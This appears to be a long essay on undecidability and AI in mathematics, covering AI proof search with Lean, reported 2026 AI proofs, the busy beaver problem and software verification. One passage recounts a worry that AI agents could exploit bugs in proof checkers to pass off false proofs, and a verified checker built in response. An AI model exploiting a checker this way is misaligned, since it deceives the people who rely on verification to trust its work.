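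Undecidability affects how long a search for a proof can take. No algorithm can calculate, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, since one could then decide provability by searching up to that limit. In any given system, some short theorems must therefore have extremely long shortest proofs. But people couldn't write those proofs out either, so they don't create work for mathematicians.

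### Guessing and checking

AI systems avoid most of the search by guessing well. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, based on the text it has learned from. If a model trained on mathematics gives the right next symbol a probability of 99%, where blind search gives it 1%, its chance of writing the whole 1,000-symbol proof correctly is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A computer can easily make that many attempts. At 90% per symbol, the chance drops to about 1 in 10^46, and the search is hopeless again.

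A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, can help the weaker model complete a proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians have adopted Lean, introduced in 2013, more widely than any other proof assistant. To use it, they formalize a proof by rewriting it as code that Lean can verify. Suppose our proof has 20 steps of 50 symbols each, and Lean checks each step as soon as the model proposes it. The weaker model gets a step right about once in 194 tries, so it needs fewer than 4,000 tries on average for the whole proof.

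This calculation makes the method look easier than it is. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. The model also has to guess which valid steps are promising, abandon dead ends, and propose intermediate results to prove separately. Still, the method tolerates many errors, since a model that hallucinates half of its steps wastes time, but Lean rejects the false ones. In formal mathematics, a second program catches hallucinations without a person reading each line, although Roden treated them as a permanent limit on AI. Every proof that Lean accepts can also be used for further training.

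### From competition problems to open ones

Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, with the help of AlphaProof, which paired a learned model with Lean. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, enough for gold. These models worked in ordinary language and within the competition's time limits. People had written the problems and knew that solutions existed.

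Open problems lack that assurance. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. The system slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results within months.

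In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented an agent in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies the steps. It solved nine problems from the large collection of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). In 2026, AI also settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

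In August, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improved a result about the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function encode the distribution of the prime numbers, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Over decades, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

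Anthropic has described how this happened. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The proof combines recent work by several mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It sets up a quadratic form that is positive on the part of a space that comes from zeros on the line and negative on the part that comes from zeros off it, then uses averages to bound the sizes of the two parts. Claude's subagents also searched for counterexamples and looked through 54 papers to see whether the result was already known. Two Anthropic mathematicians then validated the paper, and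 two outside experts examined it.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether these equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that they do, together with a formalization in Lean.

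OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first ones started, and that the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it. The effort used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

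The human share is harder to measure here because people had already found the promising route. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the proof used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It relies on "forcing", which models an outside push on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the same route with a lot of help from AI, and had just found a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began its attempt after hearing of their progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the company had used their prompts or proofs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than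 OpenAI's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In October 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts managed to unpack the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

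On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization to a wider family of functions. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

An expert contributed much more to this result than to the one in August. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding the work to the real problem. From that point, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the main advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. In July, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted a proof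 in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it still predicted one in about 2035.

Volunteers had checked the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that one checker took 28 minutes and another just over three, both on powerful machines. A person reading a page a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost a year and a half to read the written version.

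The checkers are programs too, and may have bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one to pass off a false proof. He considers this worry theoretical so far, but responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. A human referee would not remove the assumption, since mathematicians also rely on set theory.

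### A counterexample and two formalizations

On 2 December, Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits the argument to an internal Claude model, while Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. The Lean files total only 3,753 lines, and three independent checkers accepted the proof. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer, one of them by Per Enflo, who had solved the analogous problem for a broader class of spaces.

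AI has also formalized proofs that people found long ago. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher Tianyi Peng set the task, and the mathematics came from Wiles and many others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort towards the same goal since 2024.

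In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, formalized it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

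Formalizing proofs was slow and laborious until very recently. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that formalizing a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it. But by September, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir".

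### Statements that the axioms leave open

Incompleteness could have stopped any of the attempts on open problems if the usual axioms could neither prove nor refute the statement. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the axioms in this way. None of the AI results described here met this obstacle. Sutherland found that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Go Check Yourself found the same for the invariant subspace problem. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than the usual axioms of set theory, but theorems in these fields rarely need the extra strength.

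The list of successes can't show how common independence is, because an independent statement can't be added to it by being proved or refuted. OpenAI's agents attempted all the open Millennium problems in September, and the company announced a solution to one. Some of the others might be independent or just harder, and a failed search doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, Claude's 650 failed ideas in August were attempts on a hypothesis that turned out to have a proof.

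The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated as a halting question. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is true exactly if, for every whole number n greater than 1, the divisors of n add up to less than H + e^H × ln(H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A program can test one n after another and stop at the first failure. Alpöge and Claude have therefore established that this program never stops. The halting theorem doesn't rule out proving this about a particular program. If the axioms had left the hypothesis undecided, it would still have been true, because a finite calculation could have confirmed any counterexample and settled the question.

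Even when a statement is independent of the accepted axioms, machines may be able to do what mathematicians do about it. Mathematicians can prove that it is independent, and that result is a theorem like any other. Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn formalized the independence of the continuum hypothesis in Lean several years ago. Mathematicians can also argue for a new axiom that settles the statement. This takes judgment, but Gödel's theorems don't imply that humans judge axioms better than machines do.

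### What mathematicians still do

In their March paper, the art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that deep conjectures were "still currently out of reach of a completely autonomous AI". They warned that new advances might make anything they said outdated, and an advance on the Navier–Stokes problem arguably did so within six months. Their judgment was about the technology of the day and did not rest on computability.

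Most of their argument concerns the separation of proof from understanding, which the later results have made more urgent. Experienced mathematicians, they write, judge an argument partly by its "smell" before they check the details. Appearance is a poor guide to AI-generated mathematics, which can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. Lean can take over checking correctness, but a good proof also explains why the theorem is true, which parts matter most and how the ideas might apply to other problems. A Lean certificate doesn't provide that explanation.

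According to Torres, Tao places the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at the far end of a range that runs from human-readable proofs to ones that exist only in Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. Michael Rubinstein wrote the draft with the help of three AI systems, so even the explanation is not purely human work. The invariant subspace proof was much shorter and easier to digest, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of it within days.

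People disagree about whether a solution without understanding counts as progress. One reader of Fortnow's blog complained that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether the same was true of Grigori Perelman, the only person who had previously solved a Millennium problem. A third replied that Perelman's techniques had found other uses. It is too early to judge the AI proofs by that standard.

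Mathematicians also check that formal statements mean what they should, because Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. For the Riemann hypothesis, humans had done this in advance, in a project that added a formal version to Lean's main library (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). The formal version has to exclude the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are not on the critical line. The statement would be false without that exception, but too many exceptions would make it trivial and a valid proof worthless. Go Check Yourself tested the invariant subspace statement by deleting the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the result false, and the proof no longer compiled.

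AI can help with much of this too, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Software can also compare two formal statements. But whether a formal statement captures what mathematicians meant by an informal one is not a mathematically defined yes-or-no problem, so it is neither decidable nor undecidable. Undecidability therefore can't be why people stay involved. They check because a mistake would mislead them and because the formal statement is supposed to express what they meant.

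People still choose most of the problems. They put the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on the list, and OpenAI's managers decided to spend money on them. One commenter on Fortnow's post argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems current tools can solve and which approach to try. Machines have begun to make some of these choices. In August, Sumner asked Claude for one result, and it returned a different one, on a related question it had come across while working.

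How much paid work this leaves for mathematicians depends on how much people want to understand mathematics and what they will spend on it, and little on computability. Even if Hardy's mechanical rules existed and ran quickly, they would only sort statements into provable and unprovable. People would still have to decide which statements were worth asking about and work out why the true ones were true.

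## The busy beaver problem, where humans were said to have the edge

Mathematicians rarely work on halting questions directly, even when they could restate their problem as one, as they could the Riemann hypothesis. The busy beaver problem is an exception, because the aim is to find out whether each Turing machine of a given small size ever stops. No algorithm can do this for all sizes. In 2005 and 2006, researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States argued that people may be able to, so this problem is the closest there is to a direct test of whether humans are exempt from the limit.

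### Two functions that no program can compute

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962. His machines use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape filled with 0s. A machine's size is its number of states, n. For each state and symbol the machine can read, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. Among the n-state machines that eventually halt, S(n) is the most steps any of them takes, and Σ(n) is the most 1s any of them leaves on the tape.

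One of the winners with two states, A and B, has these rules:

- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, go to B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, go to B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, go to A.
- In state B, reading 1: write 1, move right, halt.

It halts after six steps and leaves four 1s. No other two-state machine beats either number, so S(2) = 6 and Σ(2) = 4.

A program that could calculate S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, one would calculate S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt, because no n-state machine that halts takes longer. These machines start on a blank tape, but the method works for any input because one can add states that write the input first. Like S, Σ is uncomputable.

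As with single halting questions, though, the theorem does not rule out finding a particular value, such as S(5) or S(50), by methods people invent for the purpose.

Forecasters have still been pessimistic about particular values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes Radó's 1963 remark that the situation with S(4) "seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later, Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 1s, but nobody could rule out another that ran longer before halting. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove these two numbers to be S(5) and Σ(5). His forecast covered both people and machines, and it rested on a judgment of difficulty that the theorem does not support.

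### The argument from one value to the next

In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), Selmer Bringsjord and six co-authors drew a more optimistic conclusion, but only for humans. They argued that human minds can hypercompute, which means doing something no Turing machine can do. Their main premise is that if people can determine Σ(n), they will eventually be able to determine Σ(n+1). The first four values were already known, so the premise implies that people can eventually determine every value.

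This contradicts the position, set out in *Hypercomputing Minds* (Hertel, 2020), that every person is a Turing machine whose complexity, measured by its states and rules, is at most some fixed number k. A fixed machine that could keep finding values of Σ forever would be computing an uncomputable function, so either people are not such machines or they cannot keep finding values forever. The limit k matters because, for any one n, some machine simply prints Σ(n). If people could become larger machines as n grew, there would be no contradiction.

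The argument therefore depends on its premise. *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem* (Kellett, 2005) quotes the then-unpublished paper's reasoning for it, which is that people will invent new techniques for representing how larger machines behave and for detecting which of them never halt, "perhaps after 100 years", perhaps after a billion. But a few successes with small n are weak evidence for a claim about all n. The record up to 2006 fits another claim just as well, that whenever one program settles Σ(n), a better program eventually settles Σ(n+1). Yet that claim is false if a single algorithm has to produce all the better programs and they must never give a wrong answer.

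The abstract calls the argument "formidable, not conclusive", which seems fair as to the second part.

### Ninety-eight machines left to the eye

In his master's thesis, which Bringsjord supervised, Owen Kellett tried to show people beating programs on actual machines. He extended a program by Kyle Ross that listed the machines of each size, adding routines that recognised several kinds of endless behaviour. The program classified every machine with up to four states but left 98 five-state machines unclassified.

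Kellett printed the tape of each of these 98 machines after every step, one line below another, and looked for patterns. In many printouts, the head sweeps back and forth over an ever wider stretch of tape, making a shape like a Christmas tree. By inspection, Kellett sorted 55 of the machines into leaning, nested and uneven varieties of Christmas tree and another 30 into varieties of counter, which write out one number after another. The other 13 fitted none of these categories. Kellett had formal proofs for only some of the 98 and, for the rest, relied on being "completely convinced" that they never halt. On this basis, Kellett declared Σ(5) confirmed in the thesis.

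Brady's prediction about Σ(5) was about Radó's machines, which write a symbol and move at each step, whereas Kellett's machines do one or the other. The two formats can compute the same functions, but they give different sets of five-state machines. Kellett's result therefore would not have refuted Brady's prediction, and a later proof about Radó's machines doesn't settle Kellett's 98.

Kellett concluded that people can make "more progress" on the problem than any program. Kellett concedes in a footnote that this assumes the only reasonable way to find Σ(n) is to classify the machines one by one. The conclusion also assumes that people can classify machines that no program can. Kellett supports this second assumption partly by defending Penrose's argument and partly by appealing to the experience of looking at diagrams. An observer may be certain at a glance that a machine never halts but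 need hours or days to write down a proof. Kellett infers that the certainty must come from visual reasoning that symbol manipulation cannot reproduce.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can also combine a fast part that recognises patterns with a slow part that constructs proofs, and the fast part will often have an answer long before the slow one. Image classifiers, for example, give confident answers without any proof. The observation does show that a person's certainty and a person's proof come from different processes, but both could be computable.

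Kellett's example of hypercomputation in nature has a similar gap. A soap film formed between two glass plates joined by pins appears to connect the pins by the shortest possible network, and there is no known fast algorithm for finding that network. Kellett takes this as a sign that physics goes beyond Turing machines. However, a program can find the shortest network by working through the possibilities, although this takes far too long for more than a few pins. A soap film that always found the answer quickly would be faster than known algorithms, but it would not compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

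In a passage that Kellett quotes, Bringsjord and colleagues themselves declared "with extreme confidence" that programs would soon prove all 98 machines to be non-halters. If they were right, none of the 98 is a machine that a person can settle and a program can't. Kellett allows for this by suggesting that a program may be able to detect each kind of endless behaviour, while only people can keep discovering new kinds without end. This argument again depends on the premise that people never get stuck.

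Hertel later offered evidence for the same conclusion from work on Radó's machines. Hertel's method encodes the tape as two whole numbers, looks for a rule by which they grow, and then proves by induction that the growth never stops. It settled 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 machines that simpler methods had left open. Hertel presented this as "a bit more evidence" for minds that hypercompute, but the induction proofs were automated, so if anything they show how much a program can do.

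### The proof of S(5)

In 2022 Tristan Stérin founded bbchallenge, an online collaboration to prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. It succeeded in 2024, 34 years after Brady's prediction.

The first task was to list the machines. The table of a five-state machine can be filled in about 16.7 trillion ways, but most differ only in the names of the states or in rules the machine never uses. To avoid this duplication, the proof starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule, and then makes a separate copy for each worthwhile way of filling that rule in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

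The collaboration then had to find out which of them halt. Those that do were easy to identify, since all of them turned out to halt within 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run quickly. To show that the others never halt, the collaboration wrote deciders, programs that each settle whether machines of some recognisable kind halt and give no answer for the rest. Each machine goes through one decider after another until one gives an answer.

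Most of the deciders use the same idea. A configuration is a complete snapshot of a machine: its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. Suppose someone finds a set of configurations with three properties:

1. The starting configuration is in the set.
2. From any configuration in the set, the machine's next step leads to another one in the set.
3. No configuration in the set is one in which the machine halts.

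Three short checks can prove that a machine never halts: its starting configuration belongs to some set, no step leads out of that set, and no configuration in the set makes the machine halt. For example, suppose a machine writes a 1 and moves right when it reads a 0, and halts when it reads a 1. The set can contain every configuration in which the head is on a 0, everything to its right is 0, and an unbroken row of 1s, possibly empty, is directly to its left. The start belongs to the set because the row can be empty. Each step adds a 1 to the row and moves the head to another 0, so the machine stays in the set. It never halts because the head is never on a 1.

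The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches. This makes the method practical, because a slightly larger set is often much simpler to describe than the exact one. Finding a suitable set can be hard, but checking one is routine if its description is simple enough. The full list follows.

| Method | Machines settled | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 175,373,810 | Finds machines that soon halt or repeat themselves, either in place or further along the tape |
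| n-gram closed position sets | 6,005,142 | Builds a closed set out of short stretches of tape |
| Repeated word lists | 6,577 | Builds a closed set in which a block that occurs several times in a row may occur any number of times |
| Finite automata, plain and weighted | 40 | Checks a ready-made description of a closed set |
| Long runs | 183 | Runs the machine until it halts |
| Individual proofs | 13 | Checks a proof written for one particular machine |
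| Conversion | 24 | Turns the machine into one that another method has settled |

Thirteen machines, about one in 14 million, needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had already singled them out in 2003, either as unsolved by his program or as ones to prove by hand. Five keep three numbers on the tape and would halt if a fixed relation between the numbers ever stopped holding. Another five run two binary counters and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment. Skelet #10 counts with sums of Fibonacci numbers on both sides of the tape and would halt if the two counts got out of sync. Skelet #17, the last to be solved, rearranges a list of numbers in a pattern related to Gray code, a way of counting that changes one digit at a time.

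Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps and then repeats the same pattern forever, with each repetition taking more than eight billion steps. Kellett relied on a printout of 300 steps for his most fully described case, but no printout would have shown that Skelet #1 would start repeating. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki discovered the repetition with simulators that skip over long stretches of predictable steps, followed by a lot of analysis.

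The final proof runs inside Coq, a proof assistant renamed Rocq in 2025. Coq checks the listing of the machines, the correctness of the deciders and the individual proofs, and also carries out the computation itself, in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who doubts the result but trusts Coq needs to read only one 121-line file, which contains the definitions and the theorem statement.

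### What people did and what programs did

People supplied nearly all the ideas. According to Blanchard and colleagues, most contributors had no academic affiliation and were students or worked in software. They designed the deciders, studied the diagrams and found the arguments for the 13 difficult machines. Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen wrote the Coq proofs for 12 of these. An anonymous contributor known as mxdys wrote the last one and released the complete proof, which also contained new deciders.

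Programs did the listing, running and checking, and some of the searching. For example, a brute-force search found most of the 17 closed sets that needed weighted automata, but the collaboration built the largest ones by hand.

AI played little part in the work. The contributors did not use AI code completion for the Coq proof, and they think it unlikely that anyone used it for the earlier deciders, most of which were written before good versions existed. They used AI when writing the paper to check spelling, shorten three paragraphs, draw figures and translate some Coq code into Python to understand it. They also report a separate test in which AI systems attempted the first 100 lemmas of the S(4) proof and proved 58.

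In 2024, people were clearly better at this task than the AI systems of the time, but a program could in principle have done what they did. Every argument in the proof, including those for the 13 machines, is a formal proof that Coq accepts, so a blind search would eventually have found it. The people who wrote these proofs saved an immense amount of time compared with such a search.

Deciders can also now settle machines that once needed a person to inspect them. Brady's proof about S(4) left 218 machines that he showed never halt, partly by reading "voluminous printouts", and Kellett cited this as a precedent for visual inspection. Brady was right about them, but the Coq proof settles all 858,909 four-state machines on its list with deciders alone. A later version of one decider reportedly settles five of the 13 difficult five-state machines as well.

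### Six states and Antihydra

For S(6) the collaboration has to deal with about 33 billion machines. One of them, which mxdys discovered in June 2025, halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one before, and the tower's height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. Nobody could run this machine to the end, and any diagram of its early steps would show it still running, so a person judging machines of this size by eye could not tell it from one that runs forever. The collaboration proved in Coq that it halts.

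Other six-state machines are hard for a different reason. In June 2024, contributors identified one they call Antihydra and found that its behaviour amounts to a short calculation. The calculation starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down. Antihydra halts if the counter ever drops below 0.

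The first numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and 454. Eight of them are even and three are odd, so the counter is at 2 × 8 − 3 = 13. If even and odd numbers continue to appear about equally often, the counter will gain half a point per round on average and drift further from 0.

One can estimate the chance of a reversal by treating each round as a coin toss. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls one point below its current level. Half the time it does so at once, and half the time it first rises by two and then has to fall by three. This gives r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the solution below 1 is about 0.618. The chance of a fall of m points is therefore 0.618^m. Simulations have taken the counter above one billion, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 1 in 10^224,394,394.

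This would presumably settle the matter by Kellett's standard of being completely convinced. The collaboration counts Antihydra as open, because the sequence isn't random and nobody knows how to prove that it keeps behaving as if it were. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a problem about a similar rule that mathematicians have tried to solve for decades. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that poor probabilistic models can give a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt. They list about a dozen six-state machines of comparable difficulty, and finding S(6) requires working out whether each of them halts. Continuing what they call a "long standing tradition of hope", they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

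But the list of undecided machines is getting shorter. It shrank from 3,571 to 1,326 during 2025, according to bbchallenge's *TYBR*, a review of that year's research. By 30 October 2026 it was down to 608 counting equivalent machines only once, or 1,303 counting them all, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. The 2025 totals may have been counted differently, so they don't show how much progress was made in 2026.

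AI has had a much larger part in this work than in the proof of S(5). bbchallenge says that AI has helped with a substantial portion of the six-state machines that the first deciders left undecided, and especially with the last thousand. This help includes finding solutions automatically and turning them into formal proofs. bbchallenge gives no percentage and does not say how much guidance people provided. Still, AI is now contributing most on the leftover machines, where Kellett said people would outperform programs.

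### Small machines that encode famous conjectures

Antihydra's question was new to mathematics when the machine was found, but people can also build machines for old questions. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts only if it finds one. Its builders used Lean to verify that it works as intended. Another machine, with 744 states, halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. For a hard conjecture by Erdős in number theory, 15 states are enough.

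Anyone who determines S(25) must therefore know, at least implicitly, whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. In principle, one could run the Goldbach machine for S(25) steps and see whether it halts. S(25) is far too large for that in practice, so the proof of its value would have to include an argument that settles the conjecture.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 established that the 744-state machine never halts. It has not brought mathematicians closer to finding S(744), which also depends on every other machine with up to 744 states, including the one for Goldbach's conjecture. To solve the busy beaver problem for a given size, people have to deal with all the machines of that size, including the awkward ones, rather than pick a single interesting one.

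A machine with 748 states sets a firmer limit. It lists every possible proof in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms on which most of mathematics rests, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. If someone could prove in ZF that S(748) is some number N, they could run the machine for N steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that it never will. This argument would be a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So if ZF is consistent, nobody can determine S(748) from these axioms.

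Later constructions use 636 and 432 states, although Blanchard and colleagues describe these reductions as awaiting verification. The first value that ZF can't determine may come much earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't determine S(20), and that the weaker axioms of ordinary arithmetic can't determine S(10). No one has proved that ZF can determine even S(6).

This limit, like that of any formal system, is the same for people and programs. Adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom only moves the limit to a machine that searches the stronger system for contradictions.

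To get from each value to the next forever, as the premise of Bringsjord and colleagues requires, people would have to keep finding true new axioms that no algorithm could supply. Penrose's argument needed the same unproven ability. None of the values found so far tests this ability. The proof of S(5) used Coq's ordinary logic and one standard axiom, that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input.

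Since 2006, people have completed only one step of the kind the premise describes, from four states to five in Radó's format, and computers did most of the work. Antihydra alone may be enough to prevent the step to six. But Bringsjord and colleagues allow people a billion years for each step, so even a long failure would not refute their premise, and finding S(6) would still leave infinitely many steps.

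## Rice's theorem and program verification

To find S(6), researchers have to determine whether each six-state machine halts, including Antihydra. Software developers have an easier task because they choose which programs to write. People who argue from Rice's theorem that humans must always verify software tend to overlook this difference. They reason that somebody has to know whether the software in a pacemaker works, and that if no machine can check every program, people must do it.

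In practice, a buyer can turn down software that nobody has shown to be safe, and the developers can rewrite it until somebody can show that it is. The argument also assumes that people can judge the programs that machines cannot. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the written version of a conference talk, rejects this assumption, arguing that limits on computation apply to humans too. A reviewer who reads an unfamiliar program and approves it may be wrong.

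Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, always gives a verdict and works on every program in a general-purpose language. Practical verification methods lack one of these features or need help from the programmer.

### Checkers that may abstain

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, does not guarantee a verdict. An analyser calculates a range that is sure to contain each variable's value however the program runs, rather than tracking the exact value.

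Suppose customers can ask the agent with the $100 refund limit for anything from $0 to $500. One version of the agent pays the request or $100, whichever is smaller. The analyser calculates that the refund lies between $0 and $100 and approves the agent. Another version sets the refund to `request - request + 50`, which is always $50. An analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that `request - request` lies between −500 and 500, so the refund could be as high as $550, and it raises a false alarm. If a range keeps growing in a loop, the analyser replaces it with a much wider one, which guarantees that the analysis finishes but causes more false alarms.

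Engineers can refine an analyser for the programs they care about. In 2003 the Cousots and their colleagues used their analyser Astrée on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of C. Astrée proved in 80 minutes that the software was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. Rice's theorem implies that Astrée raises false alarms on some harmless programs, but Airbus didn't need it to analyse those programs.

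The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), whose recent editions have included more than 30,000 tasks in C, uses a scoring system that favors abstaining over guessing. A tool earns two points for correctly reporting that a program has the required property, one for correctly reporting a violation and none for answering "unknown". It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for wrongly declaring a program correct. A tool that declared every program correct would therefore need to be right more than 94% of the time to score above zero.

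### Languages that exclude the problem

Language designers can give up generality instead. If every loop in a language repeats a number of times fixed in advance, every program in it stops. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function always finishes. Rust is a general-purpose language whose programs may run forever, but its compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, except in sections the programmer has marked unsafe.

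Any language in which every program finishes also excludes some harmless programs. Suppose that each program in such a language takes and returns a whole number, and that we can list the programs as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Given any n, an ordinary computer can run Pₙ on n and add 1 to the result, but no program in the language does this for every n. If some Pₖ did, then Pₖ(k) would equal Pₖ(k) + 1.

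For the same reason, such a language can't express its own interpreter. Developers who need an interpreter can write it in another language, as Rocq's developers do.

### Programs that come with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a third method, proof-carrying code, in 1996. The supplier of a program includes a formal proof that the program has the required property, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof. The checker doesn't have to search for anything, so it always finishes. The supplier can use any method to find the proof.

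In any sound formal system, some safe programs have no proof of safety, just as some programs that run forever have no proof that they do. But developers can avoid programs whose safety they can't prove.

Many proofs about programs are short. The following loop is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, where `a % b` is the remainder from dividing `a` by `b`:

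```
while b > 0:
    a, b = b, a % b
```

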